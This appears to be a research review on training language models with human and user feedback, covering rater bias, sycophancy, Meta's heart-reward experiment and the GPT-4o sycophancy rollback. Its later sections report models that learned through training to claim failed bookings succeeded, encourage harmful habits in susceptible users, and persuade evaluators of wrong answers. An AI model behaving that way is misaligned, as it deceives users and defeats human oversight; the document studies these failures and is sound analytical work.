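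There are several ways to reduce anchoring. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators see the model's output only after making their own judgement. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, shows people two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that showing alternatives may not be enough on its own. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on a test about deception, and 16% on a test about values. Picking one of the three answers at random would have been right 33% of the time. The order was random and the model's ranking was hidden, so the answer that misled the model probably misled people too.

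Jain and colleagues had more success giving raters evidence. They tested ten versions of an AI assistant with fact-checkers, using the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Search results and quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people rated those sentences and the AI rated the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The assistant's benefit faded as raters gained practice, and the more leading forms of help became harmful.

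### Whether follow-up messages contain usable information

Two studies reach different conclusions about the complaints and corrections that users write in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested them as training data. It took answers that users had objected to and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one from the original request alone and one that also used the objection. It then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 replacements of each type. These are the results for conversations from WildChat:

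| Model and benchmark | Before training | Request only | Request and objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the objections raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. In a second collection of chats, the objections again lowered both WildBench scores but made little difference on MT-Bench. WildBench scores may have fallen because its requests are already precise, and a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely. In fully labelled conversations, the automatic classifier used to find feedback detected only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

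Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the information in user feedback is useful but that automatic judges fail to notice the improvement. They had a model plant errors, such as a reversed condition in a program, in strong answers to 500 difficult requests. Another model then revised each faulty answer with or without a simulated user comment that explained the fix. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. With real comments from 1,000 samples of user conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

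A thumbs-down contains some information, but much less than an explanation can. In a smaller test, a comment that said only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, raised the small model's success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%, compared with 80.8% for a comment that explained the fix.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. An automatic judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% of the time for the small one. In real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge seems to have had trouble recognising solutions to problems that a model of similar ability couldn't solve without help.

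The design of the planted-error test guaranteed part of the benefit, because the comment gave the reviser the same correction that the checker later looked for. The results from real conversations avoid this problem but are less reliable. A model had first removed about half of the comments because they seemed to reflect personal wishes, and the automatic checks agreed only weakly with human readers (0.24, where 0 is chance agreement). The experiments also tested only revisions of individual answers, without training a model on the feedback.

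The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that automatic judges often chose answers written without the feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, answers that used the objection won only 19% of comparisons when the judge was given the original request alone, but 48% when it was also given the objection. This supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' view that some of the earlier failures came from the judge. But that view doesn't readily explain why Mistral scored 31.8 instead of 51.7 on WildBench, where the test questions were new and had no earlier objection to satisfy. An objection can be good evidence about how to repair one answer without being good evidence about what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they haven't tested that.

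### Estimating care without known answers

An employer can test paid raters by including some questions with known answers. This doesn't work for chatbot users, because they write their own prompts. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates people's error rates by comparing several labels for the same item, but usually only one user rates a given chatbot answer.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users pairs of answers from two models, one stronger than the other. People who read the answers should choose the stronger model more often than people who click at random. If *μ* is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, a user with attentiveness *a* chooses it with probability

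$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + a\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A user's attentiveness, *a*, equals 1 − 2*η*, where *η* is the probability that their choice flips. It ranges from 0, for a user who chooses at random, to 1. A user whose choices flip 30% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.4. If *μ* is 0.9, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 90% of the time, and a user with *a* = 0.2 chooses it 58% of the time.

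The developer doesn't know anyone's attentiveness or how many users are careless. Expectation-maximisation estimates both by starting with a guess and repeating two steps:

1. **Expectation.** Calculate how likely each user is to be attentive under the current guess. Suppose the guess is that half of users have *a* = 1 and half have *a* = 0.2. Someone who chose the stronger model in 40 of 50 comparisons is attentive with a probability of 96%. For 35 of 50, the probability is 0.2%.
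2. **Maximisation.** Update the guess, using those probabilities as weights. The new share of attentive users is the average probability. If their weighted choices favour the stronger model 86% of the time, their new attentiveness is (2 × 0.86 − 1)/(2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.9.

Once the estimates stop changing, the developer can discard ratings from the least attentive users. The method needs many choices from each person. Under the same guess, someone who picked the stronger model in 8 of 10 comparisons would have only a 66% probability of being attentive, although the proportion is the same as 40 of 50. The developers in the Cider Chat study gave less than one rating each on average.

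Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 63% to 67% in one test and from 58% to 64% in another. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, and a reward model was used in place of careful human judgement.

The choices alone can't determine both *μ* and *a*. If users choose the stronger model 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive with *μ* = 0.6 or mostly careless with *μ* = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate *μ*, so the method still needs some trusted answers, though not for every user. The two models also have to differ in quality. When both sets of answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing the truly inattentive users would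 have raised it to 67%.

The main tests also assume that *μ* is the same for everyone. But a careful user can look careless if they ask easy questions, find both models equally good and choose the stronger one only half the time, or if they really prefer the weaker model's shorter answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. They also note that one person's attention may vary, for instance falling when answers are long.

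The formula models careless choices as random, so it leaves out both shared biases and people who deliberately choose the worse answer. If the supposedly stronger model writes more fluently and raters mistake fluency for accuracy, the people most influenced by fluency will look the most attentive. The filter would then keep their ratings and discard those of people who noticed that model's errors.

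## When what people approve of differs from what they want

A careful rater who knows the subject can still approve of an output that doesn't help them. Developers can't directly measure what people want, so they use ratings as a proxy. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the thing it stands for.

### The case for training on users' approval

Most RLHF relies on expert raters who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that this optimises for preferences that researchers have defined. Expert raters often don't share the goals, circumstances or values of the people who use the product, and Han and colleagues think this mismatch becomes harder to ignore as a chatbot reaches a very large number of people. They trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which come from the users who wanted the answers.

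They also checked whether hearts correlate with lasting satisfaction. Among new users, a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. People who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users. They then trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta saw when it tried those versions on real users.

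The case for training on approval rests on three premises: users can recognise a good output, their ratings reflect that judgement, and quality keeps rising as training pushes the ratings up. Meta's figures give some support to the first two but provide little evidence about the third, because nobody had directly optimised those ten versions for hearts.

### Standards that form during grading

People often fail to recognise a bad output because they lack the knowledge. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, for example, missed most errors that broke the reporting rules. People may also fail because they have not yet decided what a good output is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who build products on language models. They used EvalGen, a tool that collects good-or-bad grades and picks automatic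 checks that agree with them. Most of the practitioners graded a model's attempts to extract names, such as those of people and companies, from 100 tweets.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

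An output that lists five names, four of them proper nouns, gets a minus under the original rule and a plus under the relaxed one. A model trained on both grades learns an average that matches neither standard, and collecting more grades won't fix this unless someone also regrades the early outputs. Several participants changed their earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those two labels would look reliable in a consistency check, but they don't reflect what the rater thought of the output.

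A changed standard may be better or worse than the old one. One participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol in front of a name while others dropped it, and learned that the criterion hadn't settled which was right. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" is more doubtful, because it fits the standard to what the model happens to produce, so approval rises even though no output has improved.

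A study of nine people doing a borrowed task can show that criteria drift exists, but not how common it is. Chatbot users rarely write down criteria, so drift would be harder to see in their ratings, but it could still be there. The dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study gave the same route very different ratings depending on what they had seen before.

### How people rate flattering advice

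Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right, whether or not they were. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots give this kind of answer and how people rate it. Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of them had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

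The Decoder quotes one example from the study. Someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park didn't provide bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit community. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the system's instructions were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally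 acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version on scales from 1 to 7:

| Participants' rating | First scenario study | Second scenario study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

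Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In the second study, participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but flattery affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

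Participants in the preprint's study often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest, and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical version. So although one could argue that they wanted reassurance and accurately rated the AI for providing it, they seem to have believed that they were getting an impartial opinion. If that is what they wanted, their ratings didn't reflect that they hadn't received it.

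The size of the preference is less certain than its direction. The experiments compared a model that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They included no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. In the live chats, also, nobody independently judged who had been right.

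Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions they might regret. In one cluster, the AI confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner toxic or wrote intimate messages that users sent word for word. Severe cases are rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

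To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another model labeled the severity of each conversation's potential for harm, and in a validation test over 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

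The pattern changes when there are signs that the harm happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements against their own values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are unsurprising because one of the signs of harm was an expression of regret, such as "it wasn't me". A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy has nothing to regret yet. Their thumbs-up is sincere, and considering the question more carefully wouldn't change it.

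These comparisons can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer. People who seek confirmation may also give more thumbs-up in general, and each rating covered a whole conversation rather than one reply. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more warmly than conversations about code.

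They also tested whether a reward model passes the preference on. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers of this sort, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of harmful ones. Ordinary training data can therefore offset the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although in this test it didn't teach the reward model to avoid such answers.

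### How training enlarges a small preference

Flattering replies scored less than one point higher in quality on Cheng and colleagues' seven-point scale. Training can turn an advantage of that sort into a large change in behaviour. The standard goal of RLHF is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward and *π*<sub>base</sub> is the model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*π*/*π*<sub>base</sub>) over the new model's answers, which measures how far the model has moved. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving. (It plays the same part as *λ* in the earlier calculation about strained raters.)

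At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. This requires *r* − *β* log(*π*/*π*<sub>base</sub>) to be the same for every answer, and solving for *π* gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, up to that common factor.

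Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some prompt are agreeable and the rest are critical, and the agreeable ones earn a reward 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, which is close to indifference. With *β* = 0.1, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. The new share is 0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8), or about 65%. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

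| Penalty *β* | Odds multiplied by | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The raters are the same in every row. Their mild preference determines the direction of the change, and the developer's choice of *β* determines most of its size.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the general condition under which this happens. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then the change in the share of endorsing answers is

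$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

with the covariance taken over the original model's answers. (The paper itself uses *β* for the inverse of the penalty.) Sycophancy increases exactly when the average of *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Under a strong penalty, this comes down to comparing average rewards. Under a weak one, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

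Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers get a reward of 0 and the remaining tenth, which are especially charming, get 0.5. The correcting answers all get 0.1, so their average is higher than the agreeing answers' average of 0.05. With *β* = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing answers slightly, from 20% to 19%. With *β* = 0.1, it raises the share to 59%, because the weight of the charming answers is multiplied by 148 and that of the correcting answers by only 2.7. A developer who had tested the reward model by comparing averages would have expected the share of agreeing answers to fall.

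The change is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original model's share of agreeing answers, so training has little effect on a model that almost never endorses a false belief. With a starting share of 0.1% and the same advantage of 0.2, the share after training would be only 0.7%.

Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers has a similar effect without changing the model that writes them. If the reward model ranks every agreeable answer above every critical one and 20% of answers are agreeable, the chosen answer is agreeable 59% of the time when picked from 4 and 97% of the time when picked from 16.

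Any bias towards agreement in the reward comes from ratings that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward favours agreement when the average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over those pairs is positive, where *p* is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. The reward can favour correction even when the agreeing answer is more likely to win in most pairs, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if *p* is 0.55 in nine pairs out of ten and 0.02 in the tenth, the average is about −0.2 and the reward favours correction.

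To see how often the tilt occurs, the paper tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user made a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-reward answer from many made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimisation therefore favoured the correction on most of these questions. They all have known right answers, though, so the test doesn't show what happens on questions that lack one, such as whether someone treated their sister fairly.

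The paper also conjectures that people who rate answers to their own prompts may believe the mistakes in those prompts and so prefer answers that agree with them, while an independent rater is less likely to have the same misconceptions. This matters for Han and colleagues' case for users as raters because, if the conjecture is right, thumbs and hearts from users should produce more sycophantic models than ratings from outsiders would. The paper doesn't test this. Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the reply that took their own side is consistent with the conjecture, but those experiments had no outside raters for comparison.

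In theory, a simple correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the first example above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the advantage and keep the share at 20%. The paper proves that a correction of this form is the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents any increase. The correction requires a reliable way to detect endorsement, even when it is implied, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper leaves the practical test to future work.

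### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues tested the premise about training directly by varying how much hearts counted while keeping everything else the same. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so the researchers trained the reward model on a million examples in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%. The model predicted well which messages would get a heart but was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

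They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both of which came from expert ratings. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
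| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The smaller increase could be anything from 1% to 19%. Both are relative to a very small base. Per million messages, the version with the highest weight received about 280 more hearts and, if the other rates hold for those messages, produced about 21,000 more messages containing "bye".

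Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In one conversation with the trained model, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

Goodbyes are the easiest change to recognise as gaming, but they probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, then raising the share of such messages by about 2 percentage points should raise the number of hearts by about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may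 really want warmth. It's hard to say how much of the rest of the increase served users.

The helpfulness score doesn't settle this. It fell by 16% in the version with the highest weight on hearts, but it comes from a reward model trained on expert ratings, and Han and colleagues argue that experts misjudge what users want. The fall may also be due to the weighting itself. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%, so training put less emphasis on helpfulness even if the two never conflicted. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together, while hearts and safety conflicted.

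They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which showed no repetitive goodbyes and lost only 5% of its helpfulness score. For later work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike Meta, which found its goodbyes in a controlled test, OpenAI released its sycophantic model to everyone. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions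 given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In that first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Within days, it published a longer account in which it blamed the combination of several changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

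The amplification formula shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. In an invented example, the primary signal scores agreeable answers 0.1 lower than critical ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 higher. The model starts with 20% agreeable answers, and *β* is 0.1. With all the weight on the primary signal, training reduces the share to 8%. With the weight split equally between the two signals, agreeable answers have a net advantage of 0.05, and training raises the share to 29%.

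OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training the model with each change removed, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Memory may have made the problem worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Meta's experiment is better evidence that a reward based on users' reactions changes a model's character, because its versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

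The GPT-4o case is more informative about why a company might not notice. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against an A/B test, in which a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. (It has since made sycophancy tests part of its release process.)

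OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they could have revealed a model that users disliked. But the update had added the thumbs ratings to the training reward. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would have done well in both training and the A/B tests, because users approved of its answers.

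## Models that learn to win approval without doing the task

GPT-4o's flattery earned approval because many users already liked being flattered. A model can also earn approval by changing what raters know, what they do, or whether the system records their judgement. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight but tells the user that the seat is confirmed, and the user leaves a thumbs-up. The rating is wrong because the user has been misinformed, not because their standards are biased, and they would withdraw it if they saw the error message. More information might not change their rating of flattery, which usually hides no such fact.

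In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues use "feedback gaming" for everything from flattery to deception. They reserve "tampering" for when a system changes people's preferences or values more deeply and lastingly.

### How trial and error finds a false claim

A model can learn to make false claims without any plan to deceive, because training can reinforce highly rated replies regardless of what the model believes or intends. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies after a failed booking wrongly say that the booking worked, and that training uses the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples. If users rate all the false confirmations that highly, they make up 16% of the positive examples. If each round of training then triples the odds of a false confirmation, the share of replies containing one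 grows from 1% to 21% after three rounds and 71% after five.

A model can learn to make the false claim gradually. A reply that plays down the error may earn slightly better ratings than one that explains it, and a later version of the model may leave the error out altogether. Williams and colleagues suggest that their model learned harmful behaviour through subtle differences of this kind, since the original model showed very little of it.

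### Training on simulated thumbs

Their experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the latest version talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels using KTO, which doesn't require paired examples. They generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings, so the model never trained on the same one twice.

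| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Therapy | The user wants to return to a harmful habit, such as drinking | Encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as gambling | The user going ahead, because simulated users then had a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
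| Politics | The user's question reveals their views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The therapy and politics results are extreme forms of flattery. In the other two settings, the model influenced the rating by changing what users knew about their booking or what they did after asking for advice.

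### Harm aimed at a few users

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, because no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The profiles described susceptible users as, for example, extremely trusting of the chatbot's advice, and the others as people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

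If 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement gains one point with them but loses one with anybody else, then encouraging everyone loses 0.96 points on average (0.02 − 0.98), whereas encouraging only susceptible users gains 0.02. Training therefore favours encouraging only the susceptible users, even though doing so would barely change the average rating.

The model also needs a good way to tell susceptible users from others. With these numbers, encouragement gains points on average only when a user is more likely than not to be susceptible. A cue might appear in 90% of susceptible users and 10% of others. If half of all users are susceptible, a user who shows the cue has a 90% chance of being susceptible. If only 2% are, the chance is 16%, and encouragement loses points.

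Further tests replaced the notes about trust with other cues. When susceptible users' profiles mentioned red objects and the others' mentioned blue ones, the model learned to target the susceptible users faster than it had with the original notes. When the opening messages were identical and only the conversation could reveal the type of user, the model gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others. These tests don't show whether a model could find a very small group from such cues, because half the users were susceptible. In the test where only 2% were, the profiles stated the trait outright.

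Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language often did not change after training, even when every user had been susceptible. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often included a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because it justified whatever training had rewarded. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this isn't firm evidence that the model had a plan.

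### Safety data and AI filters

As a possible remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers. In the therapy setting, this reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

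The other remedy was to filter the training data with another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful, whatever the user's rating. The researchers tried versions of the filter that used a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative training examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting.

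In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive, but it still missed many of these replies. These subtler diversions therefore remained among the highest-rated conversations after filtering removed the obvious lies.

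The problem was different in therapy and politics, where the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. A filter can therefore fail even when it detects bad examples well, because the model can generalise a tendency beyond the examples left in its training data.

### Simulated users and later tests

The simulated users followed instructions about what to like, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. The booking tool always failed, and real travellers would discover that they had no ticket, though perhaps only after rating the reply positively. The advice setting assumed that people who took a harmful step would enjoy it and raise their ratings. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, and the ratings of real Claude conversations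 that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that some users do.

Later studies have extended the experiment to newer models, but they aren't close replications. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 simulated therapy conversations and varied the share of users who rewarded harmful support. They then measured deception on a separate test, where the original model had a rate of 26.9%:

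| Share of biased users | Deception after KTO | Deception after copying the best-rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 31.1% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 32.2% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% of biased users is enough to make a model noticeably more deceptive, but the evidence for that threshold is weak. The percentages imply that the test had fewer than 200 questions, so a rise of three points is about five answers, and the rate of deception fell again when 20% of users were biased. The increase when all users were biased is more convincing, at least for the second method. The test measured whether dishonesty spread to other situations, not whether the model targeted susceptible therapy users.

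Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran an experiment more similar to the 2024 one, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer and larger model. Users asked about delusional ideas, such as the idea that streetlights were spying on them. The reward favoured sensible answers for sceptical users and agreement for trusting ones. The trained models learned to agree with the trusting users, but their written reasoning rarely explained why they treated the two groups differently. The result shows that a newer model can learn this pattern, but it adds no evidence that real feedback contains such a harmful incentive, because the researchers wrote the incentive into the reward.

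In another experiment, the model's weights stayed fixed while a second AI system rewrote the model's instructions to earn more reward. The new instructions described the strategy in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the harmful behaviour. This method makes it easier for a developer to see what a reward encourages, although the rewritten instructions generally earned less reward than ordinary training did.

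### Wrong answers that persuade people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training could make a model's errors harder for real people to detect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

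For the questions, training used either a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table compares the models before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
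|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by eye might make the same mistakes as the evaluators.

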